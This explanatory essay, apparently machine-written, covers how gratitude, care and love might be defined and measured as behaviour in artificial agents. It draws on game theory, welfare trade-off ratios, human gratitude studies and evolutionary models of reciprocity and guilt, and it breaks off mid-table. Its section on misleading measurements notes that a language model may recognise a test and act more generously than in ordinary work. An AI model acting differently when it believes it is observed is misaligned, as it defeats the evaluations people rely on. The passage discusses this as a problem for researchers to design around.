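# Love and gratitude among artificial agents: how they might arise, what helps or hinders them, and how to measure them

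## What love and gratitude mean as behaviour, and what "not programmed" means

An artificial agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. The simplest agents follow a fixed one-line rule, and the most elaborate run on a large language model with memory and tools. For several decades, researchers have put such agents together in games and simulated worlds to see whether they help one another. Some of the help looks like gratitude, and some looks like affection. These experiments cannot show that a program feels anything, so whether the help deserves those names depends on how we define them as behaviour. It also depends on how much of the behaviour the designers programmed.

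Suppose two agents, A and B, gather food in a simulated world. B runs short, and A gives it one unit of its own food, which is worth three units to B because B is close to starving. Many rounds later, A runs short and B feeds it. Several different causes could produce this apparent repayment. B may feed every hungry agent it meets, or follow a rule that copies a partner's last move. It may have calculated that it will get more food later if A survives. An operator may have told it to share. Or A's gift may have changed B, making it more ready to help A than before.

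Biologists also have trouble telling gratitude from self-interest in animals. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams, Krama, Igaune and Mänd on flycatchers, small birds that will attack an owl near a nest. Each pair of birds could help neighbours who had helped them earlier or neighbours who had not. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near their former helpers, two stayed at their own nest, and none helped the neighbours who had failed to help. This rules out indiscriminate kindness, but the birds may still have been protecting a useful ally.

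The observer wants to know B's disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. A single act reveals little about it, so tests of gratitude and care vary the situation and check whether B's help changes.

### Gratitude, care and love

In behavioural terms, an agent is grateful when receiving help makes it more ready to help. If B feeds A after A has helped it, but would have done so anyway, B is generous rather than grateful. A grateful B can help A in return, which is direct reciprocity, or help a third agent, which theorists call upstream reciprocity.

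Philosophers ask for more than a behavioural definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* entry describes gratitude as a beneficiary's proper response to a benefit or to beneficence, and reports substantive disagreement about its nature. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* (Telech, 2026) treats gratitude as a response to good will. A person may be glad of a lucky natural event, or of a benefit that a malicious person happened to cause, without being disposed to thank anyone. A behavioural definition cannot capture good will, but it can still separate a response to the giver from a response to wealth, by checking whether an agent becomes more generous only after a gift of food or also when good weather adds the same amount to its store.

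Care is a willingness to give something up for another's welfare even when the agent can expect no return. We can quantify it with a welfare weight, which is how much an agent values one unit of another's gain relative to one unit of its own. Suppose B can give up one unit of food to provide A with three. If B's welfare weight for A is 0.5, it values A's three units as much as 1.5 of its own, so it gives up the food. If the weight is 0.2, it values them as much as 0.6 of its own and keeps the food. B gives up the food whenever the weight is above one third.

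As behaviour, love is lasting care for a particular partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love distinguishes loving chocolate, which may only mean liking it very much, from loving a friend or a wife, which roughly means caring about that person as the person they are. It groups philosophical theories by whether they treat love as union, robust concern, valuing or emotion. The behavioural definition keeps robust concern and the particular partner but drops most of the rest. An agent that moves to any newcomer who offers slightly more food does not meet this definition, because it treats its partner only as a supplier.

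Exchange is the behaviour most easily confused with love and gratitude. In an exchange, one party helps another now to get a benefit later. Tooby and Cosmides (1996), in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, argue that exchange cannot be the only route to altruism. Banks lend most readily to people who hardly need the money, because those in the deepest trouble are the worst credit risks. By the same logic, someone who helps only for a return should drop a partner who is badly hurt, just when help matters most. Friends often do the opposite. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by the value of being irreplaceable to somebody, because a friend who has a stake in a person's survival, apart from the next favour, has reason to help when that person cannot repay.

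Imitation can also pass for gratitude. An agent that helps because it has just seen others help might copy a theft as readily. Obedience is a particular problem with language models because developers train them to follow instructions, and an agent that shares because it was told to may stop when its instructions change. A language model can also thank anyone politely, so its thanks are evidence of gratitude only if its later choices change too.

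### Lehman's machine love

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) tries to define love in a way that a machine could embody. A machine would love a person by giving unconditional support that lets them pursue their own growth and development. The idea comes from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who treated love as a skill with four aspects. Care is active concern for the loved person's life and growth. Responsibility is being able and ready to respond. Respect is wanting the person to grow in their own way and for their own sake, and knowledge is an understanding that deepens from the surface to the core. None of this requires a machine to simulate emotion, which Lehman considers ethically complicated and probably unnecessary.

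Lehman tested the four aspects in a small simulated world, where an agent tries to meet its needs, from food and shelter to creative work. He used a language model, OpenAI's davinci-003, to judge from a log of the agent's activities, as a thoughtful friend might, whether the agent was flourishing. The model could tell an agent stuck on social media from one that met friends and wrote poetry, but it misjudged agents that were thriving on social media. Lehman then let the system query each simulated user about how the activity felt, and it consistently separated the users who were thriving on social media from those who were stuck on it.

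For the knowledge aspect, the model read simulated diaries of romantic relationships and inferred whether each partner was secure, anxious or avoidant. Counting only confident predictions based on at least four diary entries, Lehman found no errors in ten simulations each of secure couples and anxious-avoidant couples. The model did worse with other mixed couples, and mostly mistook an anxious or avoidant person for secure when their partner was secure.

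No human beings took part in these tests, as Lehman acknowledges. In the first, the agent followed a fixed program and a simple script narrated what it did; in the later ones, language models played the people. The results show that a model can work with the concepts, but not whether people would benefit. The definition is still useful for agents that deal with each other, because it defines love by what an agent does. Its aspect of respect also requires help to serve what the partner is trying to do, rather than what the helper assumes is good for it, which a count of favours would miss. Lehman's machine love is universal by design, and he prefers versions that do not encourage people to bond with the machine. It is therefore a form of care rather than love, because it lacks a lasting attachment to one partner.

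### The prisoner's dilemma and the chance of meeting again

Game theorists study helping in a stripped-down form of the food example. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls a player a cooperator if it gives up an amount *c* so that somebody else gains an amount *b*, the cost and the benefit of helping. Defectors pay nothing and give nothing. When two players make this choice at the same time, they are playing the donation game, a simple case of the prisoner's dilemma. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the payoffs are:

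| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A does not help** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A is one unit better off not helping. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B helps, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. The same holds for B. If each agent looks after only itself, both get 0, although both could have had 2. Any situation with this structure is a social dilemma. In a population that mixes at random, defectors earn more than cooperators, so selection removes the cooperators, and the average payoff falls as they disappear.

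Repetition changes the arithmetic. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* that the same two players meet again, which makes the average relationship 1/(1 − *w*) rounds long. One well-known strategy for this repeated game is tit-for-tat: help in the first round, then do whatever the partner did in the round before. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − *w*) in all. A player who never helps takes 3 from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping comes out ahead when

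2/(1 − *w*) > 3, that is, when *w* > 1/3.

In general, reciprocators earn more than a defector when the chance of another meeting exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit (*w* > *c*/*b*). At *w* = 1/2, they earn 4 and the defector earns 3. At *w* = 1/4, they earn only about 2.7, which is less than the defector's 3.

Nowak's rule gives a minimum but does not guarantee cooperation. A lone reciprocator among defectors loses one unit in each new relationship and gets nothing back. On the payoffs above, with random pairing and *w* = 1/2, reciprocators must make up more than half of the population before they score higher than defectors; at *w* = 0.9, about 6 per cent is enough. The players must also not know which round is the last. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* lists this among the features of the repeated game. In a known final round nobody gains by helping, so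 both players defect. Helping in the round before then brings no return either, and cooperation unravels back to the first round.

Mistakes also do damage, because one accidental refusal between two tit-for-tat players sets off a long run of retaliation. A more generous version of the strategy always returns help and forgives a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two thirds for the values used here.

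Tit-for-tat is grateful by the bare definition, since its help depends on help received. It is about the simplest form of gratitude one could build, because it responds only to the previous round and doesn't account for the size of the favour.

Reciprocal help between unrelated individuals can evolve, but it is open to cheating, and people do not estimate *w* before they help a friend. In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) suggested that natural selection had shaped emotions to regulate this system. Friendship and sympathy prompt people to help, anger protects them against cheats, and guilt leads cheats to make amends. Gratitude governs how people respond to help, and it varies with how much the giver gave up and how much the receiver benefited. Trivers also expected selection to favour people who fake gratitude to get more help.

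On this account, gratitude exists because returning favours has tended to benefit those who do it, but a grateful individual need not be thinking of that benefit. One of the few ways an observer can tell a settled habit of gratitude from calculation is to watch what an agent does once it knows it will never meet its partner again. A calculating agent stops helping, while an agent with the habit may still return the last favour.

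### Where a disposition can come from

Training, like natural selection, can produce an agent with a disposition. In reinforcement learning, an agent typically begins with more or less random actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. A learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely in similar situations. Over many rounds, the agent's policy, its mapping from situations to actions, shifts towards the actions that earn the most total reward. Designers usually give later rewards slightly less weight than immediate ones, and this discount plays much the same role as *w*. If two agents with no memory of earlier rounds learn from the payoff table, and each receives only its own payoff, they will tend to learn not to help, because not helping always earns one unit more. Memory and a long horizon make mutual help possible, though the agents may still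 fail to learn it.

A language-model agent acquires its behaviour differently. Developers train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of human writing, then usually train it further to follow instructions. To turn the model into an agent, they wrap it in a program that supplies a description of the situation, notes from earlier events and a set of possible actions, and that carries out the action the model writes. The model usually stays fixed while the agent runs, so what the agent learns about its partners has to be stored in the notes, and it cannot help a partner in return for a favour it has no record of. Underwood's *The marionette theater of AI* describes agents on social media that make plans, decide to remember people and keep notes to do so, but sometimes forget to take them.

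Designers can build a disposition into an agent in five places. The simplest is a behaviour rule, such as a line of code that makes the agent help whoever has helped it. Another is an emotion variable, such as a number labelled "gratitude" that rises with each favour, fades with time and raises the probability of helping. In both cases the designers have written the link from favour to repayment into the code, though the resulting society may still surprise them.

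Designers can also build in helping less visibly, through the reward. If they add half of whatever A gains to B's reward, a technique called reward sharing, then a gift that takes one unit from B and gives A three leaves B half a unit ahead. B will tend to learn to give, even without an explicit instruction to help A. But rewarding something for being wanted does not ensure that it does good. When Lehman had a search process redesign his simulated world to hold the agent's attention for longer, attention and flourishing rose together at first. Then the search settled on attractive places that barely met the agent's needs.

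Selection pressure is the fourth place. Researchers who let a population evolve decide what an agent loses and gains by helping, how often partners meet again, and which strategies can arise. The last is the human text from which a language model learned, which includes many love letters, thank-you notes and accounts of returned favours. Lehman tested a model prompted to ask simulated users, with curiosity, about their experience. The model also told one unhappy user that it was sorry to hear it. Lehman had not programmed this sympathy, but expressions of sympathy are common in the text on which developers train such models. He regarded the feigned emotion as unnecessary and hoped to control it in later work.

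Whether a behaviour is emergent is a matter of degree. In the computer tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit strategies, so a person wrote the rule and the tournaments showed only that it succeeded. In an evolving population, the rule itself can emerge. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* belongs to a line of work on players whose strategies are sets of probabilities of helping, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Tit-for-tat is one such set. If mutation and selection arrive near it from a random start, nobody wrote the rule. The researchers still supplied a memory of one round, repeated rounds with the same partner, and a benefit from help that exceeds its cost. Without the memory, repayment could not have evolved.

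The strength of the evidence from any experiment depends on how much of the kindness its designers built in. When agents learn to return help from their own rewards alone, that is stronger evidence of unprogrammed gratitude than when their code keeps a gratitude score. A warm sentence from a language model is very weak evidence unless the agent also gives something up.

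## How gratitude and care can be measured in an artificial agent

Psychologists face a similar problem, because people also say thank you without meaning it. SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, gives the example of thanking somebody for a gift you secretly dislike. Participants in experiments can be just as reluctant to admit they feel little gratitude, so their own ratings are not always the best measure. Psychologists therefore also watch what people do after a favour, and whether they will give something up to help the person who did it.

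### Costly help in human experiments

The best-known experiments of this kind come from Bartlett and DeSteno's *Gratitude and prosocial behavior* (2006). A confederate of the experimenters helped some of the participants and later asked for help with something unpleasant. Participants who had been helped put in more effort. A good mood did not have the same effect, and a statistical analysis attributed the extra effort to gratitude rather than to awareness that one ought to return favours. In a second experiment, grateful participants also did more for a stranger. This effect faded in a third experiment once participants realised what had caused their feeling, which suggests that they had been helping the stranger out of gratitude towards the confederate.

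In an experiment from the same year, Tsang randomly assigned 40 participants to receive either a favour from another person or a good outcome by chance. This separated gratitude from the effect of being better off. Each participant then decided how much to give to a co-player. Those who had received the favour gave more and reported more gratitude.

Bartlett and DeSteno's result has not held up well. Peng, Malafosse and colleagues (2019), in *Gratitude, Indebtedness, and Reciprocity*, repeated the first experiment and added a measure of indebtedness, the sense of owing something. They found no evidence that receiving help made people return it, and neither gratitude nor indebtedness was associated with helping. FORRT's *Gratitude and Prosocial Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this failed attempt and no other.

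The wider literature is more favourable. Ma, Tunney and Ferguson (2017), in *Does Gratitude Enhance Prosociality*, pooled 91 studies with 18,342 participants and found an average correlation of 0.374 between gratitude and helping, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Statistically, gratitude accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences in how much people help. The average conceals large differences between kinds of gratitude and kinds of help:

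| What the studies measured | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Returning help to the giver | 0.44 |
| Helping a third party after receiving help | 0.15 |
| Gratitude for a particular benefit | 0.42 |
| Gratitude for good things in general | 0.27 |
| Help that cost money, time or effort | 0.33 |
| Help that people only reported or intended | 0.40 |

Some of these comparisons are uncertain. Only nine studies looked at help to a third party, and the difference between help that required a sacrifice and reported help could be due to chance. When Ma and colleagues entered four of the differences between studies into one model, including whether the gratitude was for a particular benefit, none remained statistically significant. A correlation also doesn't prove that gratitude causes help, since agreeable people may be prone to both. But the 59 laboratory studies, in which experimenters tried to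 induce gratitude, gave almost the same average as the surveys (0.37 against 0.39), which is some evidence of a causal effect.

The human results are too uneven to be a good standard for artificial agents, but the experimental designs are more useful. Researchers can test any agent that can give something away by comparing what it gives after a favour with what it gives after good luck, or what it gives to a benefactor with what it gives to a stranger.

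### Putting a number on care

"More help" is still a vague quantity. The welfare weight from the food example makes it precise, and psychologists use the same measure under the name welfare trade-off ratio. With *c* and *b* again standing for the cost and benefit of helping, B's welfare weight for A, written λ, is the highest cost that B will pay per unit of benefit to A:

λ = the largest *c*/*b* that B accepts.

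B therefore helps whenever *c* is less than λ*b*. To find λ, an experimenter can offer B choices in which A always gains ten units and the amount B must give up rises by one unit at a time. If B gives up five units but refuses to give up six, λ lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Many agents choose partly at random, so the experimenter repeats each offer and looks for the loss that B accepts half the time. If B refuses to help A even when it would lose nothing, λ is zero or less, and if B gives up units to make A worse off, λ is negative.

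The method assumes that a unit has the same value to both agents. A unit of food is worth little to an agent with a full store, so a well-stocked B will look kinder than a hungry B with the same disposition. The experimenter has to hold the stores equal or correct for the difference.

Social psychologists also describe people by their social value orientation, meaning how they weigh their own outcomes against other people's. A common way to express it is as an angle θ, with the value of an outcome given by

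cos θ × (own gain) + sin θ × (other's gain).

Dividing by cos θ gives an agent's own gain a weight of 1 and the other's gain a weight of tan θ, so λ = tan θ. An agent at 0° values only its own gain, and one at 45° values the other's gain as much as its own. The weight of one third, at which B would give up one unit of food to provide three, corresponds to about 18°. Researchers usually report a single angle for each person, as an attitude to others in general, but measuring gratitude and love requires a separate angle for each partner.

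In reward sharing, designers write such weights directly into an agent's reward. *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three agents, one of which receives 0.6 of its own reward plus 0.2 of each of the others' rewards. Dividing 0.2 by 0.6 gives a welfare weight of one third for each partner. With that weight, the agent would be exactly undecided about the gift of food.

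An agent whose reward includes a weight on its partner's outcome may still not act on that weight, because it may fail to learn what its reward favours. An agent with no concern for its partner can also give generously because giving increases its own reward. Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between strategic solutions to social dilemmas, which assume egoists who can influence one another's payoffs, and motivational solutions, which assume agents that give some attention to their partners' outcomes. Tests in which an agent must give up more and more of its own reward to help its partner pick up both kinds of giving. A high λ, the weight on the partner's outcome estimated from these choices, therefore shows care only if the experimenter has removed every chance that the agent will benefit later from giving.

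### Tests for an agent

An experimenter can save an artificial agent's complete state, including its notes, and run the next stage many times from the same point, which no psychologist can do with a person. In some runs A gives B ten units of food, in others B finds ten units on the ground, and in others nothing happens. B starts each run in the same state, so any consistent difference in its later choices comes from the event. The rise in λ after the gift, minus the rise after the lucky find, measures how much B's readiness to help increased because somebody had helped it.

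To help, B has to give up something that affects what it can do. This is easy to arrange in a simulated world where an agent without food dies. It is harder with a language model, which loses nothing when an experimenter deducts points from a score that has no further use. A better test is one where helping uses up some of a limited number of actions that the model needs for its own task.

Measuring λ towards both A and a stranger shows whom B is inclined to help. A rise for A alone fits direct reciprocity, and a rise for both fits upstream reciprocity. To check for imitation, the experimenter can let B watch A feed somebody else. If B's weight for A then rises as much as when A feeds B, receiving the favour added nothing. The distinction between receiving a favour and seeing one is less sharp among people. In five of the studies that Ma and colleagues reviewed, gratitude also correlated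 with helping those who had helped others, at 0.48 on average.

Human gratitude also depends on why the giver gave. Watkins and colleagues asked people to imagine a friend helping them move house. When the friend expected thanks and a favour in return, people said they would feel more indebted but less grateful, and less inclined to help. An experimenter can give B the same ten units in three ways: A chooses to hand them over, A drops them by accident, or an operator takes them from A. If B repays A equally in all three cases, it is responding only to the amount it received. Ideally, B should have to infer A's intention from what A could have done instead, because a language model that reads "A did this out of kindness" may just imitate how people in stories respond.

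Gratitude also depends on the size of the favour, though psychologists have not settled how. Trivers expected it to depend on both how much the giver gives up and how much the receiver benefits. Some experiments have found more gratitude when the giver gave up more. But in a survey of people helped by a friend, gratitude rose with the benefit, while indebtedness rose with what the friend gave up. *Evaluating Benefits, Costs, and Social Value as Predictors of Gratitude* compares ten models of how such factors combine, using experiments with 257 and 208 people. With artificial agents, an experimenter can vary the giver's loss and the receiver's benefit separately, for instance by having A give up one unit in some runs and eight in others while B always receives ten.

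The hardest test is whether agent B still helps agent A when B can expect nothing in return. The experimenter can announce that the round is the last one after A has done B a favour but before B chooses whether to help. Announcing it earlier would give A a reason not to do the favour. Alternatively, the experimenter can make A permanently unable to repay B, while B goes on living among other agents. B's choice must then stay private, because B might otherwise help A to impress the others. Help given under these conditions counts as gratitude if B gives it only after a favour, and as care if B gives it even without one.

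The experimenter tests for love by measuring λ again after a long period without favours, and once more when a newcomer offers B slightly more food than A ever did.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. B starts with the same weight for its partner A and for a stranger, C:

| Situation | Weight for A | Weight for C |
|---|---|---|
| Before any favour | 0.20 | 0.20 |
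| After B finds ten units of food | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After A gives B ten units of food | 0.60 | 0.25 |

B would give up at most two units to provide A with ten before the favour, and at most six afterwards. Finding food does not change how much B would give up, so the extra wealth did not cause the rise. C's weight rises by 0.05. If we take this as a general increase in goodwill, the remaining 0.35 of the 0.4 rise in A's weight is specific to A. Expressed as angles, B's orientation towards A rises from about 11° to 31°, and towards C from about 11° to 14°.

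An experiment might offer B only one choice, to give up one unit so that the other agent gains three. B would refuse to feed A before the favour and agree afterwards, because the weight it gives A's gains rises above one third. It would refuse to feed C, a stranger, both times, so the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the favour had no effect on the weight B gives to strangers. To detect such a small effect, the experiment has to vary how much the other agent gains for each unit B gives up.

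An entirely selfish B could produce the same figures as a grateful one. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that two agents meet again, and that a partner who returns favours would then give back ten units. Before A's favour, B might put the chance that A returns favours at one in three. Giving A ten units would then bring B two on average, so B should give up at most two to do it, which gives a measured weight of 0.2. If the favour makes B certain that A returns favours, the expected return rises to six units and the weight to 0.6. The favour also makes B slightly more hopeful about agents in general, including C. On this account, B's weight on A rises because B has learned something about A, while its concern for A stays at zero.

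Announcing the last round distinguishes the two explanations. B now has no chance of meeting A again, so a selfish B would give up nothing to help A, and its weight for A would fall from 0.6 to 0. That would imply B had only ever helped A to get help later, even before the favour, when the weight was 0.2. If the weight fell to 0.2 instead, B would have some lasting care for A, but no gratitude that outlasts the prospect of a return. If it fell to 0.5, only 0.1 of the original 0.6 would depend on future help, and the weight would still be 0.3 higher than before the favour.

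Both kinds of result need a check. An agent may keep helping in the last round because it has not understood that the round is the last, which is likely for a reinforcement learner that never encountered a known ending in training. To test for this, the experimenter can also let B plant seeds that grow only in the next round. If B stops planting but still feeds A, it has taken the ending into account. If B's weight falls to zero, the experimenter should check that B still does other useful things, such as eating, because an agent that stops doing everything when told the game is over gives no evidence about how it regards its partner.

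### How the measurements can mislead

Language models are trained on text that explains these tests, including many textbook and online accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, which often advise defecting in the final round. A model that defects in that round or repays a favour may therefore be repeating standard advice or a moral lesson from its training text. Human studies that use vignettes, which are short stories about imagined favours, run a similar risk because participants may answer with what they think people ought to do. Ma and colleagues expected gratitude to be less strongly linked with helping in vignettes than in experiments where participants took an active part. The average link was slightly stronger in vignettes (0.40 against 0.34), although the difference could be chance. To reduce this risk in models, an experimenter can change the story and the payoffs until they match no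 familiar game, and can include cases where the familiar answer does harm, such as a partner who is worse off after receiving food.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested, even if the test is new. A partner called "Player 2" and a neat list of prices are strong hints, and a model trained to be agreeable may then be more generous than it would be in ordinary work. Hiding the favour inside a longer task makes the test harder to recognise. In a shared programming project, A might fix B's error early, and many steps later B could either finish its own part or use some of its remaining actions to help with A's. If B is generous in an obvious test but not in the project, the project is the better guide to its disposition.

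Researchers often save time by asking a second language model to read the agents' conversations and rate how grateful they are. These ratings can easily reflect warm wording instead of gratitude. Researchers can test for this by keeping the record of gifts the same and rewriting the dialogue, once with affectionate thanks and once with curt replies. If the rating changes, it depends partly on tone, and the record of who gave up what is a safer measure. Relationship scores that agents declare for each other have the same weakness. Researchers who find a representation of gratitude inside a model still have to link it to choices in which the agent gives something up.

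Averages can hide the individual bonds that a study of love is meant to find. Suppose an agent has ten partners and gives one a weight of 0.6 and the other nine 0.2 each. Its average weight is 0.24, the same as that of an agent that gives every partner 0.24. Only a table with a weight for every pair of agents would show the difference. Raw counts of favours can suggest a closer bond where there is none. If B feeds its neighbour A 20 times in 40 opportunities and a distant agent twice in four, B looks much closer to A, although it helped both at the same rate.

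Experimenters can also overestimate how much evidence they have. Tsang had 40 participants, while an experimenter with a language model can collect thousands of choices in an afternoon, enough to make even a tiny rise in λ statistically significant. But running one model a thousand times with the same prompt is more like questioning one person repeatedly than surveying a thousand people. A result is more convincing when the rise is large and appears across different models, stories and wordings.

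## Gratitude and guilt as inherited traits in evolving populations

Evolutionary theorists study where gratitude comes from by treating it as an inherited trait. They put grateful and ungrateful agents into one population, let agents with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves, and watch whether gratitude spreads or dies out.

Helping a benefactor in return is easy to explain, because it benefits the agent whenever *w* exceeds *c*/*b*. Upstream reciprocity, in which an agent helped by A then helps C, is harder to explain because the agent gives something up for C, which has done nothing for it. People and animals still do this. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* gives the example of people who hold a door for whoever comes next. Masuda (2011), in *Clustering in large networks does not promote upstream reciprocity*, cites experiments in which people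 filled out tedious surveys and rats pulled a lever to feed another rat.

### Chains of passed-on help

Nowak and Roch (2007), in *Upstream reciprocity and the evolution of gratitude*, gave each player two inherited probabilities, one of helping somebody unprompted and one of passing help on after receiving it. The four resulting types include classical defectors, who never help, and classical cooperators, who help unprompted but pass nothing on, so by the behavioural definition they are generous rather than grateful. Passers-on never help unprompted but do pass on help they receive, and generous cooperators do both.

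A single unprompted act can set off a chain: A helps B, B helps C, C helps D, and so on until somebody keeps the benefit. If each recipient picks the next one at random, the help takes a random walk through the population. When every recipient passes help on with probability *p*, the average number of acts in a chain is

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.8 a chain averages 5 acts. If each act gives the recipient 3 units and takes 1 from the giver, those acts produce 15 units and use up 5, so the population as a whole gains 10.

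An agent that passes help on gives up more than it can expect to get back. It gives up 1 unit, and the chain then runs for another 4 acts on average. Among 100 agents, each of those acts has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of helping that agent, and the help is worth 3 units, so it can expect about 4 × 1/100 × 3 = 0.12 units back.

The expected return is larger in a small group, and with eight agents or fewer it exceeds the cost of helping, *c*. But selection depends on relative payoffs, and a defector in the same group receives at least as much passed-on help as everybody else without helping anyone. Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, work this out for an infinite population that mixes at random. At any moment, only a fraction *h* of the grateful type is in a grateful state and helps. Grateful agents and defectors receive help equally often,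 so the benefit *b* cancels out and the grateful type's average payoff is lower by *ch*, however common the type is. At *c* = 1 and *h* = 0.8, the gap is 0.8 units per meeting. With a mutation rate of 0.01 in their equation, grateful agents settle at about 1.2 per cent of the population, and they persist only because mutation keeps reintroducing them.

Nowak and Roch likewise concluded that upstream reciprocity does not evolve alone. They found that it can evolve when linked to direct reciprocity, in which the same partners meet again, or to spatial reciprocity, in which agents interact only with their neighbours on a line. In both cases it increases cooperation.

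### Why repeated partners and neighbours matter

Both additions increase the chance that a giver is helped in return. Suppose that recipients still respond to help with probability 0.8, but that half the time they help the giver instead of a random agent. A giver now has a 0.4 chance of an immediate return, worth 1.2 units on average for the one unit it gave up. The same holds when a grateful agent helps a stranger, because the stranger may help it in return. Gratitude towards a third party can then start a new cooperative relationship. The agent gets nothing back if the stranger is a defector, and it breaks even on average when five strangers in six respond to help in this way.

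Neighbours have a similar effect. Imagine a long line of agents, each of which helps the neighbour on its left or its right with equal chance. Let *r* be the chance that help given to a neighbour comes back before the chain dies. The neighbour acts with probability 0.8. Half of the time its help comes straight back, and otherwise it moves one place further away and has to make the same return journey twice, which has a chance of *r*². So

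*r* = 0.8 × (½ + ½*r*²),

which gives *r* = ½. The giver can expect 1.5 units back, compared with 0.12 in the mixed population of 100. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, the expected return is only about 0.8 and no longer covers the cost.

These sums assume that everybody else passes help on. Gratitude also has to hold its own where a cluster of grateful agents borders on defectors. Suppose that generous cooperators occupy one half of the line and defectors the other, and that every generous cooperator starts one chain:

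| Position on the line | Acts given | Acts received | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, one place back from the border | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defector at the border | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Generous cooperator at the border | 2.50 | 1.88 | 3.13 |
| Generous cooperator, one place back | 3.75 | 3.44 | 6.56 |
| Generous cooperator far from the border | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

The cluster of cooperators can grow even though the defector at its border earns more than the cooperator beside it. Suppose agents die at random and the two neighbours of an empty place compete to fill it, with better odds for the one with the higher payoff. If the border defector dies, a cooperator with a payoff of 3.13 competes against a defector with 0. If the border cooperator dies, the payoffs are 6.56 for the competing cooperator and 3.75 for the defector. The cooperator has better odds in both cases, so the cluster grows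 on average.

Classical cooperators, who help once and pass nothing on, can also spread along this line, but they need a higher ratio of benefit to cost. When payoffs only slightly influence who fills a place, the benefit must be more than 2 times the cost for classical cooperators, but only more than about 1.54 times for generous ones. Passing help on concentrates it inside the cluster, where most recipients share the trait, much as help among relatives tends to reach carriers of the same genes. A lone generous cooperator among defectors still gives up one unit and gets nothing.

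### Networks, reputation and internal states

Real social networks are neither lines nor random mixtures. They contain many triangles, in which two of a person's friends are also friends with each other, and triangles should help passed-on favours to return. Masuda tested this idea, starting from an earlier model by Boyd and Richerson in which *N* players stand in a ring and each can help only the next one round. If everyone else passes help on with probability *w*, a player does better to pass it on too when

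*w*^(*N*−1) > *c*/*b*.

For two players, this is the rule for direct reciprocity. At *w* = 0.8 and *c*/*b* = 1/3, the ring can have at most five players.

Masuda extended the condition to any network, where it requires the chance of help returning before the chain ends to exceed *c*/*b*. He then calculated how reliably players would have to pass help on in five kinds of network, first with 20 players and an average of four neighbours each, then with 200 players and an average of six. Triangles lowered the requirement only slightly. Players had to be more reliable in larger networks, even when triangles were plentiful. In all the cases he computed, once one player had reason to defect, others followed until nobody helped. A player in this model cannot tell which neighbour has stopped giving, so it gives less to all of them, including those that still give.

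Networks with a few very well-connected players, known as scale-free networks, did worst in Masuda's calculations. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* (2009), had found that such networks favour upstream reciprocity. Masuda's later model tests whether a single player would gain by defecting when everyone else helps, whereas in the earlier, evolutionary model, strategies spread through the network and a well-connected player's success can influence many neighbours. So a network can help gratitude spread and still leave individual players with a reason to abandon it.

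Reputation can also protect grateful agents. Dubey and Chakraborty add agents that help only those with a good public image, which is called downstream reciprocity. These agents don't help defectors, who have a bad image, but they do help the fraction *g* of grateful agents who have a good one. The grateful type earns more than the defectors once the share of reputation-based helpers exceeds *ch*/(*bg*). With a benefit *b* of 3, a cost *c* of 1, and *h* and *g* both at 0.8, this threshold is one third. Depending on the parameters, all three types can then coexist, the reputation-based helpers can take over, or the outcome can depend on the starting mix.

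Their simulations of finite networks gave less clear-cut results. The population can end up as a rich mixture of types or as reputation-based helpers alone, depending on whether experiences and reputations change for everyone at once or for only a few agents at a time. Under every rule and population size they tried, grateful agents were most common at an intermediate number of neighbours, because more contacts also meant more exposure to defectors. Reputation mostly raised cooperation, but it did not always favour gratitude.

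Masuda names one exception to the rule that upstream reciprocity, also called generalised reciprocity, needs help from another mechanism. The exception is the model in *Cooperation among non-relatives evolves by state-dependent generalized reciprocity* (Barta, McNamara and colleagues, 2010). The paper starts from the observation that remembering partners or reputations places heavy demands on an animal's mental capacity. In its model, an animal's readiness to help depends on an internal state that changes with each encounter, so the animal needs no record of who did what. This state can carry the effect of several past encounters, so one refusal need not end the animal's willingness to help. It is closer to a mood than to a rule for passing on the last favour, and it is easy to give to an artificial agent.

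### Guilt with a price

Guilt is a response to harm an agent has done, whereas gratitude is a response to help it has received. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) models guilt in simple software agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A guilt-prone agent that defects loses an amount γ, the guilt cost, from its own payoff. Some agents always take this loss after defecting. Others, which the paper calls social, take it only if the partner also shows guilt for its own defections. Checking on the partner has a separate social cost, γ*s*.

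The population starts with equal chances of six strategies:

| Strategy | First round | Guilt after defecting | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperator | Helps | None | Helps |
| Unemotional defector | Defects | None | Defects |
| Non-social, unreformed | Defects | Always | Defects |
| Non-social, reformed | Defects | Always | Helps |
| Social, unreformed | Defects | If the partner shows guilt | Defects |
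| Social, reformed | Defects | If the partner shows guilt | Helps if it felt guilt |

The effect of the partner's guilt is easiest to see in a worked case. Take ten rounds, a benefit of 2, a cost of 1, a guilt cost of 1.5 and a social cost of 0.1. The total scores of the strategies in the left column are:

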